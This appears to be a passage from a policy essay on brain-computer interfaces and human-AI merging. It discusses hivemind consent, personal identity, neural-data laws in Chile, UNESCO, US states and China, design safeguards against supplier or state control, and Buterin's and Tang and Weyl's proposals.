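Danaher and Petersen first answer the objection that people cannot stop being individuals. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that each human body has to settle on one course of action, so the person has to act as one agent. Tim Christie adds that humans are separate organisms, unlike bees in a hive. Danaher and Petersen reply that culture already makes people somewhat like bees, and that some people, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, have no strong sense of a lasting self. But Strawson still has to decide what his one body will do next.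 Their better reply is that Korsgaard and Christie describe people as they are now, and that technology might change this.

The second objection is that societies have already tried putting the group first, and millions of people died. Danaher and Petersen answer that communists wanted equality and an end to capitalism, and did not aim to create a single mind. They add that past attempts may have failed because people could not stop being individuals, and that technology might change this. The latter answer is more worrying, because technology could stop people complaining about a famine without giving them food.

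The third objection concerns consent. Some critics say that agreeing to join a hivemind would be like agreeing to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that a slave keeps a sense of self but loses freedom, which need not happen in a hivemind. They think members who kept enough individuality should be free to leave, while those who lost it completely would be more like people who had chosen euthanasia. They also insist that nobody should force people to join, at least until most of society has already made the change.

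### Would the person survive the merge?

The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* that people may lose their identity by enhancing their brains. Her book *Artificial You* (2019) explains why, and imagines a shop that sells brain chips, including one called Hive Mind that lets customers experience their loved ones' thoughts. Many enthusiasts for merging think a person is a pattern of information, such as memories and ways of thinking, that could continue in a machine. Schneider replies that enhancement changes the pattern, and nobody has explained how much it can change before it belongs to somebody else. A machine could also run two copies of the pattern, and they could not both be the original person.

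A customer might therefore be paying for her own replacement. The person who left the shop would remember walking in and would probably be delighted with the purchase, even if she were a replacement. Schneider's argument shows that satisfied customers would be poor evidence that people survive merging, though it does not show that merging ends a person's life.

Zohny and Savulescu think the speed of the change matters. They distinguish direct links between a person's mental states, such as remembering last year's plans, from the longer chain that such links form over a lifetime. A slow merger might preserve the direct links, but a sudden one might break them, which they describe as a kind of death. For example, if a woman lost 2 per cent of her remaining original memories and values each year, she would have about 36 per cent left after 50 years, and her friends might take the change for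 ordinary ageing. A sudden merger might replace the same amount in an afternoon. A slow merger would be gentler, but she might never face a step big enough to make her object.

People may also be able to share experiences without becoming one person. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins with a bridge of tissue between their brains. Zohny and Savulescu describe how each can report what the other's eyes see, and how Krista reacts when Tatiana eats food that Krista dislikes. Their different reactions to the same food suggest that they are still two people. Two adults might not adapt as well to having their brains linked, but the sisters' case gives some reason to think that people could have much of the intimacy that Danaher and Petersen want without merging into a group mind.

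Torres objects, on behalf of humanity as a whole, to merging, and distinguishes technology that improves human lives from technology that replaces human beings with something else. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the outcome Altman considers good would mean human extinction. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* says mergers would leave fewer separate human beings, and warns that current debates neglect both the pressures and the temptations to merge.

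If everybody freely chose to merge, it is not obvious that the end of the species would wrong anyone. Torres has a stronger case if only some people choose to merge and the rest have to live with the result. People who refused might be outcompeted, as Dean Ball fears, or find that a group mind made all the important decisions. They would have lost a great deal, even if every member of the group was happy.

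### Can someone agree to lose the wish to leave?

The comparison with euthanasia covers only people who disappear completely, and even then it leaves out that a hivemind would go on using their brains and bodies. If the hivemind had an operator, the operator would profit from that use and so would be a poor source of advice about whether to join.

Most mergers would probably be less complete, leaving a person who still exists but wants different things. Zohny and Savulescu consider whether people could protect themselves with an advance directive, a document that sets out what should happen if they later become unable to decide. Before merging with her partner, a woman might write that doctors must disconnect her if the link changes her core values. Suppose it does, and she now wants to stay connected. She is calm and competent and can give her reasons. The doctors must either overrule her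 present wishes or ignore the directive she signed. Zohny and Savulescu conclude that advance directives are not well suited to cases like this.

Somebody might also cause the change on purpose. In another of their imagined cases, Sarah and her partner use brain stimulation to improve each other's moods. Whenever she begins to doubt the relationship, he secretly stimulates brain areas involved in emotion and decisions, and she mistakes the renewed attachment for her own. Current stimulation is probably too weak to do this reliably, but if it worked, he would be wronging her because she never agreed to it.

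The case would be harder to judge if she had agreed. After a bad year, Sarah might reasonably ask her partner to calm her doubts so that they could stop arguing. But the same stimulation would still calm her doubts if he later became cruel. By agreeing to it while he was kind, she would have given up the feelings most likely to make her notice the change.

Many ordinary choices also change what people want. Danaher defended merging again in a published exchange with the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who set aside doubts about the technology and questioned whether merging minds was a good idea. The exchange raised the possibility that merging is a "transformative experience", the philosopher L. A. Paul's term for an experience that people cannot properly evaluate until they have had it. Paul's best-known example is having a child. Nobody could validly choose to become a parent if valid consent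 required people to predict how their values would change.

That would be absurd, so people must be able to consent to some changes of this kind. But parents can still regret their choice, and nobody can remotely adjust their love for their children. A link designed to remove the wish to leave would differ on both counts. Sarah could validly consent to the risk that merging would change her in ways she could not foresee, but it is much more doubtful that she could validly give someone else the power to make sure she never minded the changes.

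Danaher and Petersen sensibly recommend that people try moderate links before doing anything irreversible. Members could also disconnect for a month every year and decide then whether to return. This would be an imperfect safeguard, because a disconnected person is not a neutral judge. The woman who lost her NeuroVista implant felt that part of her was missing, and someone in that state might rejoin mainly to stop the feeling. The break would need to last until that feeling faded, and nobody knows how long that would take.

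The merged and separated versions of people might also disagree. Zohny and Savulescu imagine two people who share one mind for most of the week and separate for a few hours. The merged mind wants to take antidepressants, but one or both of the separate people don't. Zohny and Savulescu would weigh the interests of all three. For the decision to leave, it seems simpler and better to end the merger if either person wants out during the hours apart. Zohny and Savulescu themselves say it is unclear why anyone should have to share their experiences with another person. The partner who wanted to stay might suffer badly, but the two could merge again if leaving proved to be a mistake, as long as somebody still maintained the link.

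Members of a permanent merger would never be disconnected from the group. A person could consent to the operation, as people consent to other irreversible surgery, if she understood the risks and nobody pressured her. But her consent would cover only what she knew that day. If the operator changed the group's goals ten years later, it could not treat her original signature as approval, and asking her while she was connected would not show what she would have said on her own.

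## Which rules and designs would keep power spread out?

Existing laws restrict the collection of brain data fairly well, but they do much less about devices that stimulate the brain, and very little about assistants that influence opinions. Good design can fill some of these gaps, because a company cannot misuse data it never receives or switch on a circuit that the device does not have. But a government that controls the suppliers could bypass most safeguards, and competition could push people into accepting devices they would rather refuse.

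### Laws on brain data

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that technology respect people's mental integrity and that the law protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* describes how the Supreme Court applied this in 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, sued Emotiv, an American company whose headset had recorded his brain waves. BusinessLIVE's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023) reports that Emotiv automatically sent such data to the cloud and could use it for research unless the user opted out. Emotiv told the court that users signed consent forms and that it anonymised data before using it for research. The court still found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's mental integrity and privacy, and ordered it to delete his data.

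The court also told Chile's public health authority to make sure the headset complied with the law. In 2024 the authority concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use. That put it outside the authority's usual powers. Chileans can therefore go to court after a company misuses their brain data, but no regulator is clearly responsible for preventing the misuse. It is also unclear how far the constitution protects scores that software calculates from brain activity, such as a stress rating. A bill with more detailed rules had passed the Senate and was before the lower house in April 2026.

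The broadest set of rules comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, whose member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to prevent neurotechnology from being used for social control or to enforce political conformity. Workers should be free to refuse it or stop using it at any time. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that governments should ban marketing to people in their sleep and the manipulative use of neural data in recommendation systems. The recommendation also covers heart rate, eye movements and other data that can reveal a mental state without measuring the brain.

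The recommendation addresses reading, writing and some kinds of steering, but it isn't binding. It may still influence binding laws, as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI did when the European Union wrote its AI Act. Since February 2025 that act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This is one of the few binding rules aimed directly at steering, but it would be hard to prove significant harm from an assistant whose selection of facts slightly favoured one party.

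American states have mostly added brain data to their existing privacy laws. *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (Pluribus News, 2026) counted five state laws before Delaware added a sixth in September 2026. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four and finds that their definitions leave large gaps.

| State | Takes effect | Main limit |
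|---|---|---|
| **Colorado** | August 2024 | Covers neural data only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify someone |
| **California** | January 2025 | Applies stricter rules only if a company uses the data to infer something about a person |
| **Montana** | October 2025 | May bind only companies that handle genetic data |
| **Vermont** | May 2026 | Contains no definitions or penalties |
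| **Connecticut** | July 2026 | Covers the brain and spinal cord but no other nerves |
| **Delaware** | January 2027 | Exempts companies that handle few people's data |

Colorado's limit may exclude almost all neural data, since companies rarely use brain activity to identify people. Connecticut's law goes further and generally stops companies from processing neural data unless this is reasonably necessary or the consumer expressly agrees, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). But consent offers limited protection if an implant won't work without it.

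Victory also points out that companies can often learn the same things without measuring the brain, for example from someone's heart rate, breathing and speech. Delaware's law deals with part of this problem. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) explains that the law requires consent for neural data and treats an inference as sensitive if a company uses it to reveal something in a protected category. But the law would not stop an assistant from slanting its answers to everybody in the same way, because that requires no personal data.

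Vermont came closest to regulating write access. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. An earlier version, which the House passed, would have required written consent for each category of action in which a device bypassed someone's conscious decisions. It would not have counted consent obtained by stimulating the person's brain without their awareness, and each violation could have cost up to $10,000. These provisions would have helped Sarah, whose partner secretly calmed her doubts about him. The final law dropped them and asked an advisory council to recommend definitions and protections by 15 January 2027.

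How a law is enforced matters as much as how it is worded. Most of the bills that states considered in early 2026 relied on state attorneys general for enforcement, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026), though some in Illinois and Vermont would have let individuals sue. A right to sue would help users whose attorney general had other priorities, but it could also expose a small company to ruinous claims over a minor mistake.

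At the federal level, U.S. Congress' *MIND Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from three Democratic senators, would order the Federal Trade Commission to conduct a year-long study covering manipulation, the sale of brain data in bankruptcies and long-term support for implant users. The bill would place no new duties on private companies, but it would eventually restrict what federal agencies could buy or operate. Under the bill's deadlines, those restrictions would begin no later than about two years and eight months after it passed. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* listed the bill as still in committee in mid-2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

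China combines ethical guidance with a strong push to develop the industry. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024) call on researchers to obtain written consent and let volunteers withdraw at any stage. They also say that devices for healthy people should not replace or weaken human decision-making until the devices have proved better than people and society has agreed to their use. These principles are sensible and cover devices that write to the brain as well as those that read from it, but they are not binding. The guidelines also forbid research that would "disrupt social stability", a phrase that could protect the government more than its citizens.

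China's industrial plan has firmer targets. The *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025), issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and six other state bodies, calls for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre that published a translation of the plan, says it encourages uses including surveillance. CSET's *Key Takeaways for “Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research”* also finds that Chinese ministry documents describe a broader plan to "merge" human and machine intelligence.

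China is also writing technical standards. One that takes effect in September 2027 sets quality requirements for the brain-wave data used to train AI in medical devices, according to Xinhua's *China issues world's first medical-device standard for AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026). This should make devices safer and more accurate, but more accurate devices would also be better at surveillance.

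### Designs that limit the operator

Keeping brain data on the user's own equipment is the simplest protection against surveillance by the implant's supplier. The implant sends its signals to the user's phone or laptop, which decodes them and passes on only the command, such as "open this file". The supplier never receives the recordings, so it cannot sell them, lose them to thieves or hand them to the police.

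The main drawbacks of decoding brain signals on the user's own devices are heat, shorter battery life and lower accuracy. An implant with 1,024 electrodes that took 20,000 ten-bit samples a second from each would produce about 205 million bits a second. It can safely warm the surrounding tissue by only a degree or two, so it has to discard most of this data before transmitting. A language model on a phone is also weaker than one in a data centre, so it would probably correct fewer errors. The company would also have fewer recordings to improve its decoder. It could instead have each device adjust the decoder using its own user's recordings and send back only the changes to the software, though these can also reveal something about the user.

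A device that processes data locally can still influence its user. A model that drafts replies, for example, can favour certain opinions wherever it runs. But a local model would have to keep the same slant for everyone until its next update, which would make the slant easier for outsiders to find.

The safest default is to build devices without the hardware to stimulate the brain. If a setting merely turns stimulation off, someone can change it later, but a software update cannot add a missing circuit. Many people who just want to control a cursor need only a device that reads brain signals.

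Others would lose a great deal. In 2021 Flesher and colleagues reported in *Science* on a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. When a second set of electrodes gave him sensations of touch, his median time to pick up and move objects fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. Devices that interrupt seizures or treat depression also have to stimulate the brain. A fixed circuit could limit the current in such devices, and an off switch could work without the company's software. Limiting the current would prevent burns and seizures, but not manipulation if a weak current was enough to change someone's mood.

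Users could also have the right to refuse updates. The device would install new software only if the company had signed it and the user had approved it, and it would keep the old version in case the new one was worse. This wouldn't have helped people who wanted to keep GPT-4o, because OpenAI ran that model on its own computers. For a hosted assistant, the company would have to keep old models running for a promised period, at some expense, or let users download them.

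Refusing updates can be dangerous. In 2017 Abbott offered new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because hackers could exploit a flaw in the old version. Past experience suggested that the update would completely disable about 0.003 per cent of the devices, or roughly 14. Some patients could reasonably decide to wait, but their pacemakers would stay vulnerable until they were updated. Companies could make the choice easier by releasing security fixes separately from changes to what a device does. Users could then accept security fixes almost automatically and look more carefully at the other changes.

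Open standards would make it easier to leave a supplier. If every implant sent its signals in a published format, a user could switch to another company's decoder without more surgery. If changing the software cost only £3,000, the supplier in the earlier example could charge an extra £50 a month instead of £1,000.

Such standards are at an early stage. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Standardization and Application of Brain-computer Interface (BCI)* (2025) describes an international committee's efforts to bring researchers and industry together. *China sets up BCI standardization working group amid commercialization push* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China formed a group in November 2026 with teams for areas including hardware, software, data and safety governance. A common method for testing decoders was released at an industry event the same day. An executive at a Chinese medical equipment company told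 Zhang that accuracy figures of 85 and 90 per cent had previously been impossible to compare because companies used different data. Comparable tests would help buyers choose, but they wouldn't make one company's decoder work with another's implant. Setting a common format too early could lock the industry into poor technology, and if parts from two companies failed together, each company could blame the other.

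Having several suppliers helps only if they don't all depend on one chokepoint, such as a single source of chips, or on models that make the same mistakes. A large buyer such as a health service could split its contracts between suppliers that share neither weakness, though it would pay more and have to train staff on more than one system.

The last safeguard is to protect users if the company that made their implant fails. The woman who lost her NeuroVista implant and the people left with unsupported Second Sight implants needed money that did not depend on the manufacturer's survival. A regulator could require companies to pay into an independent fund before each operation. If support cost £2,000 a year and was guaranteed for ten years, the company would have to set aside about £20,000 per patient, less any interest. An independent body could also hold the software and designs, and release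 them to another manufacturer if the company failed. These measures would raise prices and could keep small companies out of the market, which would leave users with fewer suppliers.

The fund should cover removal as well as repair. Under China's guidelines, doctors should decide after a study whether to remove an implant, on grounds of safety. That is reasonable when surgery would be dangerous, but patients also need a say, as the NeuroVista case shows. Some designs also make removal harder than others. Synchron's device is fairly easy to put in but much harder to take out, because the lining of the blood vessel grows over it.

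### Buterin's case for enhancement under the user's control

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that merging could help people keep control of very powerful AI. He disliked the idea of a single world authority running such AI, because that authority would have too much power. He was also unsure that many competing AIs would stay balanced, partly because of his experience with Ethereum.

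Ethereum runs on thousands of computers, and it is safer if they use programs written by different teams, so that one error cannot bring down the whole network. At one point, more than 70 per cent of the network ran a program called Prysm. Its share later fell below 45 per cent, but only because people made an effort to switch. Buterin concluded that this kind of balance does not maintain itself.

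He therefore preferred to start with tools that keep people closely involved in an AI's work, then move to brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually uploaded minds. If a person gives feedback at every step, there is less reason to hand long-term planning to the AI, and so less chance that it will pursue a plan nobody wanted. He also thought this approach would attract engineers who would ignore a demand to stop building. The approach is part of a wider programme he called d/acc, which favours technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority.

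Buterin's argument is more careful than Altman's or Musk's because he asks who controls the machine. But it faces niplav's objection that the person becomes the bottleneck. Suppose an AI needs one second for each of 100 steps and a person needs ten seconds to approve each one. The task takes about 18 minutes with the person's approval and less than two minutes without it. A faster brain link would transmit the person's answers sooner, but it wouldn't make the person think faster.

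To control a device, users also need to know what it is doing. In a 2025 essay on openness and verifiability, Buterin argued that users need both a published design and a way to confirm that their device matches it. For software, several independent groups can turn the published code into a working program and calculate a short digital fingerprint from it. If their fingerprints match the device's, it is probably running the same program. A chip could be designed to report a false fingerprint, so somebody also has to inspect samples of the hardware.

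Few patients could do any of this themselves. UN News (2025) quotes UNESCO's Dafna Feinholz, who compares neurotechnology to a restaurant where customers can complain about a bad meal without knowing how to cook. Independent inspectors could act for users, provided the company did not choose the inspectors. But openness helps attackers look for flaws and may discourage companies that want to protect expensive research.

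### Tang and Weyl's plurality

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl focus on groups instead of individual devices. Their 2024 book *Plurality*, written with many contributors, argues for technology that helps people cooperate across their differences without removing them. They reject both rule by a small technical elite and a world in which everyone fends for themselves. Under their approach, the people who live by a shared value system would keep revising its rules, and agreement between groups that usually disagree would count for more than a large majority within one group.

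Taiwan has tried something similar. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask about online scams, and about 450 people then met online in groups of ten. They supported making platforms verify advertisers and share responsibility for losses from fraudulent advertisements. Parliament passed rules along these lines the same year. The problem was narrow and almost everyone opposed the fraudsters, so this is weak evidence that the method could settle deeper conflicts. But the process gave ordinary people some influence over companies whose software they could not change.

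Weyl also helped develop quadratic voting, which lets people show how much they care about an issue. Each person gets a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on an issue takes *n*² credits. With 100 credits, someone could cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. Each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, so a passionate minority can win on the issues it cares about most but not on everything.

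The method is vulnerable to anyone who controls other people's votes. One person with 10,000 credits could cast 100 votes on an issue, but an operator who steered 100 people with 100 credits each could get 1,000. In *Decentralized Society* (2022), Weyl, Puja Ohlhaver and Buterin propose giving less weight to people whose affiliations suggest they act together. If the system treated the 100 people as one voter, they would have only 100 votes between them. The same rule could stop a group mind from outvoting everyone else just by having many bodies.

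However, people may vote alike because they share a real problem, so a discount could penalise tenants who all object to the same landlord. It would also require records of which groups people belong to, and whoever kept those records and calculated the discounts would have considerable power. It might be safer to publish the results with and without the discount, so that people could see whether it changed the outcome.

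### A state that ignores the rules

A privacy law offers little protection when the government that should enforce it wants the data. UNESCO can object to social control but cannot stop it, and a court order telling a security service to delete recordings would work only if the service obeyed. China's guidelines and industrial plan show how a state can endorse consent and human autonomy while encouraging surveillance.

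Some designs would still slow such a government down. If recordings were stored on people's own laptops, it could seize one person's, but it would need to seize millions of laptops to monitor a population. If they were stored in a central database, one order to the company could give it access to them all. It could not make a device stimulate the brain if the device had no means of doing so. People who had already downloaded an AI model could keep using it after the government forced the official assistant to change its answers, though they might have to do so secretly.

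Software updates would be an obvious target for anyone seeking central control, so a device could accept an update only if at least four out of five independent organisations had signed it. Suppose a government has a 30 per cent chance of coercing any one of them. Its chance of coercing at least four would be about 3 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if it had to coerce only the manufacturer. This works only if the organisations are really independent, which would probably mean putting them in different countries. Urgent security fixes would also be delayed while they waited for four signatures.

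None of this would stop a government that banned foreign devices and ordered its own. Other countries could refuse to sell it parts, but a state with its own industry could manage without imports. The MIND Act's study would cover such export restrictions. At that stage, the best protection would be courts, soldiers and engineers who refused to cooperate. Safeguards therefore do the most good if a country adopts them before a government that wants to remove them takes power.

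### When refusing integration costs too much

Even safe devices could leave people with little choice about using them. Suppose two equally good lawyers compete for a promotion worth 10 points, so each can expect 5. An implant would guarantee victory over a rival without one, but its risks and the loss of privacy would take 3 points from whoever gets it. If only one lawyer gets the implant, that lawyer ends up with 7 points and the other with 0. If both get it, each can expect only 2. Each does better with the implant whatever the other does, so both get it and end up worse off than if neither had.

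A rule that took more than 2 points from implant users would remove the temptation. For example, the firm could agree not to reward the extra output. But the rule would be hard to enforce if the advantage came from an AI assistant that a lawyer used at home. It would also be a bad rule if the technology did more than help one lawyer beat another. Banning an implant that helped surgeons, for example, would mean they saved fewer patients.

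Employers have their own reasons to press for adoption. Fortune (2018) reported an estimate that brain-monitoring equipment had raised revenue at a Chinese power grid by 2 billion yuan, about $315 million at the time. It would be hard to separate the headsets' effect from that of other changes, but managers who believed the figure would want their staff to wear them. Safety can be a better reason. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a University of Rome system that monitors pilots' and surgeons' attention and stress. It also includes another group's warning that monitoring employees could infringe their freedom of thought. Passengers have a legitimate interest in their pilot's alertness, though longer rest between flights might protect them without brain monitoring.

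UNESCO recommends that governments prohibit direct and indirect pressure to use enhancement. A 1988 American law that stops most private employers from requiring lie detector tests is a useful precedent. It doesn't rely on each worker's consent, which would mean little if everyone who refused lost the job. But it exempts government employers, so a similar law on brain devices would need to cover them too.

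For AI assistants, which are already widespread, the most practical protection may be to guarantee that people can do essential things, such as see a doctor, claim a benefit or apply to a university, without using a particular assistant. Keeping staff and paper forms for a shrinking minority would be expensive, and the service might be slower. The alternative would still be worth paying for, because it would also help people whose assistant failed or whose supplier cut them off.

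No country can fully remove the pressure to enhance people on its own. If a country limits enhancement and a rival doesn't, the country's companies may lose business and its army may fear falling behind. An agreement would need inspections, and inspectors could count surgical implants more easily than they could check how heavily officials relied on AI. Countries could start by agreeing not to require implants for soldiers, prisoners or state employees, because they are the people least able to refuse.
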